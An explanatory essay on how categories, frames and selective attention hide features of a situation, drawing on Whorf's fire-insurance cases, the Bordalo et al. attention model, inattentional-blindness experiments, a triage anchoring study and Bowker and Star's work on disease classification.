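# How categories and frames hide features of a situation, and how to find what they hide

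## Categories, frames and the features they leave out

People sort situations into familiar categories and then attend to what usually matters for each category. They leave other features out of their judgement, sometimes even when those features are in plain view. Sociologists, psychologists, economists and engineers have all studied this, under headings such as classification, framing and selective attention. People need categories, because a doctor or records clerk who treated every case as new would never finish a morning's work. But categories cause problems when the outcome depends on a feature people left out.

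### Whorf's petrol drums

A much-repeated example comes from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who also worked for the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, where he analysed many hundreds of reports on how fires and explosions had started. In *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, Whorf (1941) recalled that people take great care around full petrol drums but smoke and toss cigarette stubs about near "empty" ones. The empty drums are perhaps more dangerous, because they hold explosive vapour.

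Whorf's explanation depends on two meanings of the word "empty". It can mean roughly void or inert, or it can describe a container whose usual contents are gone, even if vapour, dregs or rubbish remain inside. People call the drum "empty" in the second sense and then behave around it as if it were inert.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 1994 that petrol vapour is invisible. A drum containing only vapour looks the same as a drum with nothing in it, so he held that a careless worker was misled by what he saw, not by the English language. Pinker retells the case as a single worker's accident, but Whorf describes a general tendency and reports no particular explosion at the drums. Ignorance would also explain the behaviour, if the workers had never learned that the dregs of a petrol drum give off an explosive gas.

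Whorf's essay does not settle this. It does not describe what the workers knew about vapour. The reports also covered fires, so a worker who called a drum empty but still put out his cigarette would not have appeared in them. However, workers could have had clues other than how a drum looked, such as the smell of petrol or knowing what the drum used to hold.

Pinker's point about appearances works less well for some of the other fires in the essay. At a lead-reclaiming works, someone dumped a pile of "scrap lead" beside a coal-fired melting pot. The pile was lead sheets from old radio condensers with paraffin paper still between them, and the paraffin blazed up and burned off half the roof. Anyone who picked up a sheet could probably have seen the paper. In a drying room for hides, a fan at the intake end blew air across the hides towards a vent. A bearing on the fan overheated and started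 a fire, and the fan drove the flames down the room, destroying the whole stock. Whorf blamed the name "blower", which suggests a machine that belongs behind the thing it blows on. At the vent end, the fan would have drawn air over the hides and carried any flames outdoors. Whoever planned the room could see the whole layout, although habit might explain the fan's position as well as its name does.

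Ignorance of chemistry seems to explain another of the fires better than language does. A wood distillation plant had insulated its metal stills with a composition that the staff called "spun limestone", and nobody protected it from flame. Acetic acid fumes from the stills turned part of the limestone into calcium acetate, which gives off flammable acetone when heated. The covering burned vigorously, to everyone's surprise. Whorf blamed the carelessness on the ending "-stone". But limestone does not burn, so the name was a fair guide when the plant installed the covering. The staff did not know that the fumes could make it flammable.

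Whorf went on from these cases to argue that the grammar of a language shapes its speakers' notions of time and matter. Most of the later dispute is about this much larger thesis. Casasanto (2016), in *Linguistic relativity*, reports that many scholars agree with Pinker that it is "wrong, all wrong". The drum example does not depend on it, because that example compares two labels within one language. The only dispute there is whether sorting drums into full and empty changed how people behaved around them.

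The mistake with the drums can also be explained without the word "empty". Sorting drums by whether they contain liquid works for deciding which ones to refill. The mistake is to use the same sorting to decide where to smoke, for which the liquid level is a poor guide. Workers who marked the drums with chalk and never spoke the word "empty" could make the same mistake. This explanation is weaker than Whorf's because it depends only on how the drums are grouped, not on vocabulary, but it is more useful to anyone who works with codes, logs or forms.

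A claim that a category led someone to overlook a property needs evidence that the same person, with the same eyesight and knowledge, would have taken account of that property under another category. Whorf had no comparison that could show this, and much of the difficulty in later cases, including some famous ones, is finding one.

### The basic terms

A *feature* is any property of a situation that could matter to a decision. The use-by date on milk is a feature for a shopper, whether or not the shopper looks at it. Vapour in a drum is a feature even if nobody in the yard has thought of it.

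A *category* is a group of cases that people treat as alike for some purpose. "White laundry" groups shirts with pillowcases because both can go through the same hot wash. The grouping doesn't help with ironing, because shirts and pillowcases need to be ironed differently.

A *classification* is a set of categories into which people sort cases so that they can do some work with them. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes these categories as boxes, literal or metaphorical. One of its household examples is the medicine cabinet, where medicines that children must not take go on a higher shelf. Ideally, a classification sorts by a consistent principle, its categories do not overlap, and it has a place for every case. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met all of these requirements, and they doubted that any could. Even the medicine cabinet's categories overlap,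 because a syrup that is safe for a ten-year-old but dangerous for a toddler belongs on both shelves.

A *residual category*, such as "other", "miscellaneous" or "not elsewhere classified", holds whatever fits nowhere else. Star grew up in a part of Rhode Island where children greeted a newcomer by asking "what are you?" and expected an answer in fractions, such as half Portuguese and a quarter Italian. Star answered that she was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English. The other children looked puzzled or asked whether that meant she was not Catholic. As is typical with residual categories, they could place her only by what she was not, and they made no use of the details in her answer.

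*Selective attention* means giving weight to some features and little or none to others that are equally available. A customer who compares two phone contracts by monthly price and ignores the contract length printed beside it is attending selectively. The dispute over the drums is about whether the danger was equally available to the workers. If they could not detect the vapour, their carelessness was not selective attention, whatever they called the drums. If they could smell it, or knew what petrol dregs do, it may have been.

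### Frames and framing effects

A *frame* is a person's or group's understanding of what kind of situation this is, which guides what they look for and how they interpret it. Someone who hears shouting through a wall and thinks it is a quarrel will listen for threats and breaking crockery. If they think it is a rehearsal, they will take a scream as part of the play. The sociologist Erving Goffman popularized the term in *Frame Analysis* (1974), where a frame is roughly a person's working answer to "What is going on here?" A frame is wider than a category. The category "empty" applies to a drum, while a frame covers the whole scene, including which categories are worth applying to it.

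Psychologists and economists use a similar phrase, *framing effect*, for something else. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. Shoppers may prefer mince labelled "75 per cent lean" to mince labelled "25 per cent fat", although each number follows from the other. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the effect famous in 1981 with a choice between programmes against a disease, which they described to some people in terms of lives saved and to others in terms of deaths.

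Framing effects are easy to confuse with frames in Goffman's sense, and the confusion leads to bad arguments. In a framing effect, both groups have the same facts, and the wording changes how they feel about them. People with different frames in Goffman's sense may come away with different facts, because they looked for different things. An experiment on the wording of mince labels therefore gives little support to the claim that a manager's frame made them miss a warning. The drums add a complication, because "full of explosive vapour" includes a fact that "empty" leaves out. If a foreman repainted the labels and the smoking stopped, the new wording might have changed what the workers paid attention to, or it might just have told them something they hadn't known.

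### Three ways of being effectively invisible

When an inquiry concludes that a danger was effectively invisible to the people responsible, it may mean that nobody noticed the danger, that somebody noticed it but did not record it, or that somebody recorded it but nobody used the record.

Another of Whorf's fires involved a feature that nobody perceived. A workman had taken to hanging a coat on a little-used electric wall heater. One night a watchman came in and snapped a switch, meaning to turn on the light. No light appeared, and he concluded that it had burned out. He had actually turned on the heater, but the coat hid its glow until the coat caught fire and set the building alight. The coat explains most of his mistake, but perhaps not all of it. His one remaining clue was that the switch seemed to do nothing, and a burned-out light was a familiar explanation that gave him no reason to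 look further. People can also miss a feature in plain view when their attention is elsewhere.

In other cases, people notice a feature but the record has no place for it. Bowker and Star point out that when a school system sorts students by standardised tests, it values some kinds of knowledge and makes others invisible. A teacher may know that one pupil can settle any quarrel in the playground, but the test score doesn't include this, so an admissions officer who works from the scores will never learn of it. Sometimes the omission is deliberate: the people who keep a record may acknowledge an anomaly but decide that adding it to the system would cost too much money or cause too much political trouble. Whorf's own insurance work had a similar gap. Whorf analysed fires and presented the results in terms of physical conditions, such as defective wiring or a missing air space between a metal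 flue and the woodwork. He came to see that what a situation meant to the people in it was sometimes a factor in the fire, but the analysis had left this out because it was not a physical condition.

The last possibility is that the feature is recorded but has no effect. A garage writes on an invoice that the rear tyres are close to the legal limit. The driver reads the total, pays, files the invoice and sets off on a long motorway journey. The mechanic noticed the wear and the form had room to record it, so a closer inspection or a better form would not have helped. The driver treated the invoice as a bill and checked only the amount.

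These differences decide what an investigator can conclude from the documents. If the warning about the tyres is on the invoice, nobody can fairly claim that the garage missed the wear, and the inquiry moves to the driver. If the invoice doesn't mention the tyres, the mechanic may have missed the wear, or may have seen it and had no line on the form to record it. It takes an interview or a private notebook to tell which. Each problem also needs its own remedy, whether that is taking the coat off the heater, adding a line to the form, or changing what the reader does with the invoice.

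A *neglected feature* is one that was available to the decision-maker but had no effect on what anybody recorded or did. Examples are the unused note about the tyres and the playground skill that the teacher knew about. The term excludes features that no one could have detected, because in hindsight almost everything looks as if it had been available.

### Where the account comes from

The sociological part of this account has a fairly clear line of descent. In a 1903 essay on what they called primitive classification, the French sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss argued that people first sorted things the way they sorted themselves, by clan and by half of the tribe, so that the categories reflect the society as well as the things sorted. In 1974 Goffman studied the single encounter, in which the people present have to work out what is happening. Bowker and Star returned to large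 schemes in 1999, above all the international list of diseases and causes of death, and asked what becomes invisible to the people who work with them. In 2008 Sarah Kaplan, who studies organisations, added conflict by describing how managers in one company competed to have their own frame guide its strategy. Whorf stands somewhat apart from this line. His interest in the fires became a theory through the linguist Edward Sapir, with whom he studied at Yale.

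### The order of work

People who work with a set of categories, or who have to judge a claim that such a set blinded someone, do best to learn how categories hide features before looking for what they hide. They can start with one person's attention and then turn to an organisation's shared codes and logs. The search goes faster with some idea of where omissions collect. Where something has already gone wrong, as with the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, the investigator also has to work out from the documents how a warning came to be treated as routine.

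Only then is there enough information to test whether the category caused the neglect, or whether ignorance, poor visibility or somebody's interests would explain it better. The test should come before any remedy, because a new label on a drum won't help a worker whose problem is that nobody has told them about vapour. If the category is at fault, the remaining work is to get people to notice the feature, get a group with a different frame to act on it and, where the same omission keeps returning, change the categories. Much of this work is slow, and changing the categories costs money and can make old records hard to compare with new ones.

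## How a familiar category directs one person's attention

A shopper who sees jam on a supermarket shelf tends to think about its price. If the shop puts the same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, the shopper thinks more about its taste. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice*, a mathematical account of how a category can change what people attend to even when their tastes and information stay the same.

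### Categorising first, attending second

In the model, someone who faces a choice first works out what kind of problem it is by comparing it with categories of problems they have solved before, such as "buying" and "consuming". Each category includes the setting where those problems usually came up and how much attention the person usually gave each feature. People mostly buy jam in shops, where they look hard at the price, and mostly eat it at home, where they notice the taste and hardly think about the price.

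The person then settles on the category that matches best. A category has an advantage if its usual setting resembles the current one, or if the person has used it often or recently. Somebody who was poor for years has often used the category "buying", so the model predicts that they will keep watching prices even after their income has risen.

Finally, the person adopts the category's *attention weights*, which are numbers for how strongly each feature counts in a judgement. A weight of 1 gives a feature its full effect, and a weight of 0 gives it none. The person scores the options using these weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

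People in the model also ignore details of the setting that don't fit the category they are trying out. The paper's simplified formulas let us calculate how much this matters. Suppose that settings range from 0, a supermarket, to 1, the shopper's own kitchen. A shopper who is equally familiar with both categories switches from "buying" to "consuming" at 0.5. If "buying" is 10 per cent more familiar, the switch comes at 0.85, compared with about 0.67 if the shopper paid full attention to the setting. Once "buying" is more than about 14 per cent more familiar, the shopper never switches, even in the kitchen. The economists chose these formulas partly because they are easy to work with, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show how a small difference in experience could lead someone to keep using the same category in almost every setting.

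### Two valves

When nothing is uncertain, the model reduces to a short formula. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2025) give it in an earlier version of the same paper:

value = (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price)

Suppose a factory needs a valve. Valve A has quality 6 and price 3, and valve B has quality 9 and price 5, on scales where one point of price cancels one point of quality. An engineer who sees the job as an urgent repair might give quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 0.2. Valve A then scores 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, and valve B scores 9 − 1 = 8. A purchasing clerk who sees the job as restocking might swap the weights.

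| Who chooses | Quality weight | Price weight | Price of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.4 | 8 | B |
| Clerk | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | −1.8 | −3.2 | A |
| Someone with full weights | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Engineer | 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 5.4 | 7.4 | B |
| Someone with full weights | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | A |

The engineer and the clerk have read the same catalogue, and both have the figures right. At first the engineer's neglect of price does no harm, because a buyer who weighed everything fully would also choose B. When B's price rises to 8, the engineer still chooses B, although A is now the better buy. The engineer would keep choosing B until its price passed 18, whereas the buyer with full weights would switch to A at 6.

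A person may therefore be neglecting a feature if it changes a lot and their choice doesn't. But the choices alone don't show whether the person overlooked the feature or had good reason to give it little weight. If an hour's stoppage costs the factory more than any valve, the engineer is right to care little about price, and the weight of 0.2 reflects how much price matters to the factory. It is better evidence of inattention if the same engineer, with the same catalogue and costs, weighs price differently when the form calls the job "restocking".

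### When a cue switches the category

Each category comes with its own set of weights, so one new cue can change several weights at once by changing the category. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a jam recall. A shopper who thinks of jam as something to buy has never considered that a jar might be spoiled. Then the news covers a contaminated batch in detail. The possibility of a bad jar fits "consuming", which gives quality full weight whether it is good or bad, much better than it fits "buying". If the coverage is prominent enough, the shopper switches to "consuming" and starts to worry about quality. The shopper also gives price less attention and, in this example, ignores how unlikely a bad jar is.

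Suppose a normal jar is worth 6 to the shopper, a contaminated jar is worth −10, and one jar in a thousand is contaminated. Somebody who weighed both outcomes by their probabilities would value a jar at about 5.98. The shopper in the model treats the two outcomes as equally likely and values it at −2, so the shop could not sell it at any price. A standard economic model would predict only a small drop in what the shopper will pay. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, would predict a larger drop because it assumes people exaggerate small probabilities, but it would not predict that the shopper stops caring about discounts. A shop that cut its prices during a recall could therefore partly test the model.

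The example also helps explain why people ignore a risk one month and overreact to it the next. A brief notice may not be prominent enough to cause a switch, so shoppers ignore it.

Some features of a situation belong to none of the categories a person is likely to use. The economist Richard Thaler asked people what it costs the owner to drink a bottle of wine bought for $20 and now worth $75. Many people said $0 or $20. The economist's answer is $75, because the owner could have sold the bottle at the price given in the question. In the model, people who think of "consuming" feel almost no cost, and people who think of "buying" remember the $20. Neither category includes the rise in value, because people don't usually think about it when they pay for wine or drink it. A wine trader does think about it, and makes the mistake less often. Getting the others to see the bottle as a purchase instead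 of a drink would only change their answer from $0 to $20, which is also wrong.

### The same numbers in two stories

Bordalo and colleagues take the model's categories as given, using two for shopping and two for statistical problems, and leave the question of where categories come from to later work. A researcher could therefore argue in a circle, inferring the category from a choice and then using the category to explain that choice. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of attention that is separate from the choice.

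*How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. Two groups of online participants were given a problem with the same numbers. In one version, a computer picks urn A a quarter of the time and urn B otherwise. Four fifths of the balls in A are green, but only a fifth of those in B. The computer draws a green ball, and participants are asked how likely it is that the ball came from A. In the other version, a quarter of a town's taxis are Green and the rest are Blue. A witness to a hit-and-run accident, who gets the colour right 80 per cent of the time, says that the taxi was Green.

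The correct answer to both is 57 per cent. With the urns, many people answered 25 per cent, how often the computer picks A, while others answered 80 or 50 per cent. With the taxis, far more people answered at or near 80 per cent, the witness's accuracy, and ignored how few Green taxis there were. Hardly anyone answered near the group's average. When the same people solved both versions, much of the difference between the versions came from people switching from one number to the other. People would behave this way if they used one feature and left out the other, and the pattern is hard to explain if everyone was combining both numbers slightly badly.

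Coin tosses gave a similar result. Participants judged whether a particular mixed run or a run of all heads was more common from a fair coin. The two are equally likely at any length. For runs of two tosses, 54.8 per cent of participants gave exactly even odds, but for runs of six only 40.7 per cent did, and the average estimate for the all-heads run fell from 47.2 to 35.4 per cent. The researchers attribute this to people noticing the share of heads in a long run and no longer thinking about the individual tosses. They tested this by rewording the question to draw attention to the tosses that differed between the two runs. Fewer people then made the mistake, and fewer reported having thought about the share of heads.

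These experiments provide the comparison missing from Whorf's petrol drum example, since people received the same facts and had the same reasons to get the answer right. But the experiments used puzzles with a stated answer, which people solved online in one sitting. A manager who has used the same category for ten years may be harder to persuade to drop it, or may have good reasons for using it that a puzzle leaves out.

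### Does one feature gain attention at another's expense?

Psychologists used attention weights long before economists did. In Robert Nosofsky's 1986 model of category learning, a person sorts a new item by comparing it with items they remember. The model multiplies the difference between two items on each feature by that feature's attention weight, then adds up the results to get a distance. The greater the distance, the less alike the items seem, and the person tends to put the new item with the ones it most resembles.

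A hypothetical storekeeper remembers one narrow red heating valve and one wide blue water valve. A narrow blue valve arrives. If width and colour each have a weight of 0.5, and a mismatch on either counts as 1, the new valve is at a distance of 0.5 from both, so the storekeeper can only guess. With experience, the storekeeper learns that width matters and colour hardly does, and the weights change to 0.9 for width and 0.1 for colour. The new valve is now 0.1 from the heating valve and 0.9 from the water valve, and the model gives a 69 per cent chance that the storekeeper puts it in the heating box.

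The weights in Nosofsky's model always add up to one, so giving more weight to width means giving less to colour. The model by Bordalo and colleagues has no such rule, so a buyer can give full weight to both price and quality. The rule makes no difference in a single choice, because doubling or halving all the weights leaves the order of the options unchanged. But if attention has a fixed total, a storekeeper who starts watching width should get worse at learning about colour.

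The evidence is mostly against a fixed supply of attention. *As Within, so Without, as Above, so Below* (Weichart, Galdo and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which attending to one feature did not stop animals or people from learning about another. People also take in irrelevant items when a visual task is easy, and shut them out only when it becomes demanding. Members of the same group compared versions of a learning model on data from five studies, and the version with a fixed supply did poorly. The best version let features compete and limited how many a person used at once. People apparently prefer to judge by a few features even when they could manage more.

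An eye-tracking experiment that Weichart and colleagues discuss comes close to showing categorising and attending as they happen. Each picture had three features, and the first showed which of the other two mattered for that picture. Once people had learned this, they looked at the first feature, then at the one it indicated. They ignored the remaining one, though it was in plain view and mattered in the other half of the pictures.

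It is less clear how people learn where to look. Several successors to Nosofsky's model assume that people shift attention in proportion to their errors. *Rethinking the role of error in attentional learning* (Blair, Walshe and colleagues, 2011) tested this assumption by comparing two such models, ALCOVE and RASHNL, with people doing the same task. It scored each learner's "error bias", which is +1 if attention shifts only after wrong answers, 0 if it shifts equally after wrong and right answers, and −1 if it shifts only after right ones. The simulated learners had a median of 0.86 for both models. After the models were fitted to human answers, the medians were still 0.76 for ALCOVE and 0.67 for RASHNL. The median for people was 0.03.

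Of eight data sets with 384 participants in total, seven showed little or no error bias. In the eighth, participants learned to look only at the one feature that mattered, so their gaze hardly moved after correct answers, and most of the remaining movement came after mistakes.

The study could not test whether the supply of attention is fixed, because it measured attention as each feature's share of looking time, and shares always add up to one. It also leaves open whether mistakes affect attention after a delay or gradually over time. But it suggests that people do not immediately start looking elsewhere after a mistake. In the worst case, the feature they neglect is the one that would reveal the mistake. Economists call such a mistake an attentionally stable error.

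### Trick cards, gorillas and what people can still detect

The wine drinker knows that the bottle is worth $75. Expectations can also act earlier, on what a person perceives in the first place.

In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed 28 students playing cards for fractions of a second, lengthening the exposure until the student named the card correctly. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Students typically recognised a normal card at 28 milliseconds but needed 114 for a trick card, and they failed to identify about one trick card in ten even after a full second. Almost all of them reported a trick card as an ordinary one at least once, for example by calling a red six of spades a six of hearts or a normal black six of spades. Some saw the colour of a trick card as brown or purple. The first trick card a student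 saw took about 360 milliseconds to recognise, but one that came after two or three others took only 84. The students' eyesight had not changed, so the improvement probably came from learning that trick cards were possible. However, people are more likely to guess when exposures are very short, and they tend to guess cards that exist.

The best-known demonstration of missing something in plain view is Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris's 1999 experiment. Viewers watched a video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and counted one team's passes. During the video, a person in a gorilla suit or, in some versions, a woman with an umbrella walked through the players. Of the 192 viewers, 46 per cent reported nothing unusual. Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something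 else.

The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of the people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those counting the white team's. Everyone had the gorilla in view, but the instruction to follow white shirts made dark things irrelevant. This is close to the comparison needed to support a claim about categories, although the viewers were following an assigned task rather than using a category of their own.

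In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe ran a similar test with 24 radiologists, who searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Training made the radiologists much better than untrained people at finding nodules, but most still missed the gorilla. Because a gorilla has no medical meaning, the study does not show how often radiologists miss something that matters, such as a broken rib, while they search for nodules.

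These experiments rely on what people say afterwards. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments, with more than 25,000 participants, on whether people who say they noticed nothing really saw nothing. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6 per cent of this group answered correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a larger experiment, even the 204 people who were most certain they had seen nothing did better than chance.

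In other versions, the researchers showed some people no extra object, to measure how readily people said yes. In the largest experiment, 71 per cent of those who were shown an object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2 per cent of those who were not. Together, these figures indicate a bias towards answering no. People may say no because they are unsure, or because they fear looking as if they had neglected the task.

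The effects were small when the object was harder to notice. In the largest experiment it stayed on screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. Those who denied seeing it were right about its colour only about 52 per cent of the time and its shape about 55 per cent (converted from the researchers' sensitivity scores), and they did no better than chance on which side it had been. These are group results, so the 63.6 per cent in the first experiment could mean that about a quarter of the deniers had clearly seen the line and the rest guessed, or that nearly all of them had a faint impression. Nartker and colleagues prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree, and the data are consistent with this but don't prove it. One reviewer described the paper's conclusion as "modest but important", which seems fair.

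This makes a witness's "I saw nothing" weaker evidence than it sounds in an investigation of a missed warning. The witness may have registered something and discounted it. But people in the experiments showed what they had taken in only after somebody told them that an object had been there and asked a specific question about it. A radiologist reading a scan gets no such prompt, so a faint trace of the gorilla would probably not have helped.

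### A note from triage

Few studies have looked for this kind of neglect in large numbers of real decisions. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had a diagnosis of heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill.

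Before the doctor saw a patient, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit. This was usually "shortness of breath" or something similar, but in 4.1 per cent of visits the note also mentioned heart failure. The researchers compared visits with and without that mention, adjusting for age, previous clots, pulse, severity of heart failure and other differences. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that differences in doctors' caution would not distort the result.

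| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors who read "heart failure" in the note did more of the tests that go with heart failure and fewer of the tests for a clot. The categorise-then-attend model predicts this pattern, but a sensible doctor would also do this if the note was good evidence that heart failure was the cause. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether the label misled the doctors or gave them useful information.

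The mention of heart failure in a patient's notes was probably informative. Patients whose notes mentioned it had generally had the condition for longer and had spent more time in hospital with it. They were also less likely to have had a clot before, or to have a fast pulse or a recent cancer, all of which make a clot more likely. The study does not report how often heart failure caused the breathlessness.

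But the label seems to have contained little information about clots. Within 30 days, doctors had found clots in about the same share of both groups. The uncertainty is wide, and the true rate for the labelled patients could have been about a fifth lower than for the others, but testing fell by about a third. Doctors need not test in exact proportion to risk, but it is hard to justify the whole drop by a difference in risk that may not exist. All these patients already had heart failure in their records, so the note mostly repeated something the doctor could have looked up.

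The evidence that diagnosis was delayed is weaker. About 4,400 visits had the label, and by the study's unadjusted percentages the emergency departments found a clot in only about two of those patients. At the rate for everyone else, they would have found about eleven. If doctors never tested some labelled patients for a clot, the 30-day figure understates the risk for that group, but it also includes any clots that formed after the visit.

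The doctors may also have been reacting to what patients told them, not to the words on the form. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing, and Ly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Their records also left out some of what the doctors saw, such as leg swelling, which suggests heart failure if it is in both legs and a clot if it is in only one.

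*Anchoring* may not be the best name for what happened. The term usually describes the pull of a starting value, and *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that even a random number can have this effect. A triage note isn't random, and it names a category rather than a quantity. After two critics discussed anchoring, Ly and Song (2023), in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, agreed that earlier studies had concentrated on numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful. In such an experiment, doctors would read identical cases with randomly chosen notes. That would remove the differences between patients, although doctors may respond differently to a case on paper than to someone gasping in front of them.

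Most likely, the label was partly informative and doctors gave it too much weight. Evidence for heart failure counts against a clot only to the extent that heart failure explains the breathlessness, and a patient can have both. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. This might reduce the problem, but it would also withhold whatever information the nurse's judgement added.

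### When neglect is sensible

About one in ninety of the breathless patients in the triage study had a clot diagnosed within a month. Testing all of them would take about ninety tests for each clot, and scanning brings delay, radiation and false alarms. Doctors have to leave most possible causes of breathlessness uninvestigated in most patients. The researchers object to the choice of which patients went without a test.

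In one model of attention that Weichart and colleagues describe, a person keeps looking at features until the expected benefit of the next look is no longer worth the time and effort. In the valve example, if B costs 5, checking its price gains the engineer nothing, because B is the better buy anyway. If B costs 8, ignoring the price loses 2 points, the difference between A's 3 and B's 1. If checking takes effort worth 0.1 of a point, it is worthwhile when there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the price has gone up to 8, since 5 per cent of 2 is 0.1. The engineer is therefore right not to check the price of a cheap part if it hardly ever changes.

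This calculation needs a reasonable estimate of how often the feature matters, and a category can preserve an outdated one. The engineer may have learned to ignore valve prices when they were stable, and someone who never looks at prices won't notice when they start to move. Bordalo and colleagues give a more serious example, in which people who focus on price pass up valuable medical care to save a small fee. Watching small costs was a good habit when money was short, but it is harmful when a treatment's benefits far outweigh the fee.

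People can also neglect a feature because they never had a reason to think it mattered, as seaweed farmers in Indonesia did with the size of the pods they planted. Ignoring pod size saved them effort too, but they had not weighed that against the value of the information. The engineer's habit is easier to defend because it is based on some knowledge of prices, and it is easy to make safer. With a note to check valve prices once a year, or whenever the supplier changes, the engineer would notice a rise to 8 without having to think about price during every repair.

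## How a shared classification hides things from an organisation

An engineer who ignores valve prices can still look them up in a catalogue, but people in a large organisation often can't recover what a classification left out. One person sees the case and ticks a box, another adds up the ticks, and a third, who has never seen a case, decides what to do about the total. Even if the third person is careful and attentive, they can't consider features of the cases that the boxes didn't record.

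Bowker and Star traced how this happens in several large record systems. Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes countries use to report illnesses and causes of death. They worked largely from archives, including those of the World Health Organization in Geneva, and looked for old decisions about the codes that their users had forgotten or never known about.

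### Why working systems fall short of the ideal

Bowker and Star give mostly ordinary reasons why working classification systems are inconsistent, overlapping or incomplete. A library may shelve its books by the Library of Congress scheme but keep best sellers on a separate rental shelf and lock up the rare and pornographic ones. Nobody changes the catalogue numbers, so someone who knows the library only through its catalogue can't tell that the librarian also sorts by popularity and respectability.

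The disease list classifies illnesses by at least four principles. Some codes group them by the part of the body they affect and others by their cause, so a lung infection could reasonably go in either group unless the coders have a rule. Doctors may also disagree about which category a patient belongs in, especially if the disease is controversial or considered shameful.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Doctors have to enter something wherever the record requires a diagnosis, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the patient, so a full column doesn't show that they knew the diagnoses.

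### From the deathbed to the table

A list of causes of death loses information before any death is recorded, when a committee decides how long the list will be. The original version had about 200 diseases, because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Deaths from other diseases were not counted separately.

A longer list of illnesses brings its own problems, because many people die with more than one and somebody has to decide which to count. Bowker and Star cite a 1927 manual on this problem that listed some 8,300 terms, which gave about 34 million possible pairs. A complete guide for doctors would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Certificates with three illnesses would have added about 95 billion combinations.

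The doctor who signs the certificate has no such guide, and often finds the job boring, low in status and of no medical importance. Bowker and Star write that people "do not do the ideal job, but the doable job". Studies of death certificates repeatedly found that doctors had favourite categories, which varied by region. Autopsies were rare, and their results often disagreed with the code on the form. These findings date from the 1980s or earlier, so today's error rates may be different. Even a careful doctor can have a favourite category. If a patient of 88 had a weak heart, failing kidneys and pneumonia, there may be no way to tell which was decisive, and nobody will query the familiar choice.

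In other cases the doctor knows the cause but records a different one. If the family will see the certificate, the doctor may record syphilis as heart failure or suicide as a stroke. Some countries avoid this by using two documents, one for the funeral director and an anonymous one for the health department. Patients can have similar reasons to avoid a label. One American academic and her psychoanalyst used to choose a diagnosis for her insurance form every year. It had to sound serious and long-lasting but be harmless if it leaked. They settled on obsessive-compulsive because they thought no university would hold that against her.

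Clerks then add up the codes. Suppose that in one year 1,000 people in a district die of heart failure and 100 die of syphilis, and that doctors write "heart failure" on 60 of the syphilis certificates. The table will show 1,060 deaths from heart failure and 40 from syphilis. The syphilis figure is 60 per cent too low, but the heart failure figure is only 6 per cent too high, which could pass for the effect of a hard winter. Somebody who checks the table will probably see nothing strange in the heart failure figure, and may decide that the district hardly needs a syphilis clinic.

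Mistakes cancel out in a total only if they run in both directions. If one doctor overuses "stroke" and another overuses "heart failure", their errors partly offset each other in the national figures. If doctors across a whole region overuse the same diagnosis, collecting more death certificates makes the table look more reliable without making it more accurate. Bowker and Star suggest that Japan's low rate of heart attacks partly reflects what doctors there expect to find. They give no figures, and the Seven Countries Study, which began in the 1950s and diagnosed heart disease by common criteria, also found little of it in Japan. The way doctors record deaths can therefore explain at most part of the low rate.

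People who use totals from a shared database may not know that the clerks who entered the data disagreed about what to count. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering data into a medical database. One thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other thinks of it as a routine procedure and includes it. A third person later uses the database to show a court how common abortion is. The figure is too low by an unknown amount, and no one could tell this from the figure alone.

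The passage of time can mislead readers in the same way, and Bowker and Star may have been misled themselves. They report from a seventeenth-century table of deaths that 31 people "succumbed to wolves" in 1650. But wolves had probably died out in England by then, and "wolf" was also a name for an ulcerating tumour. The London list of deaths for 1632 has a single line for "Cancer, and Wolf". The clerks who wrote these lists presumably knew what the word meant and didn't need to explain it to each other.

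### Scattering the unknown

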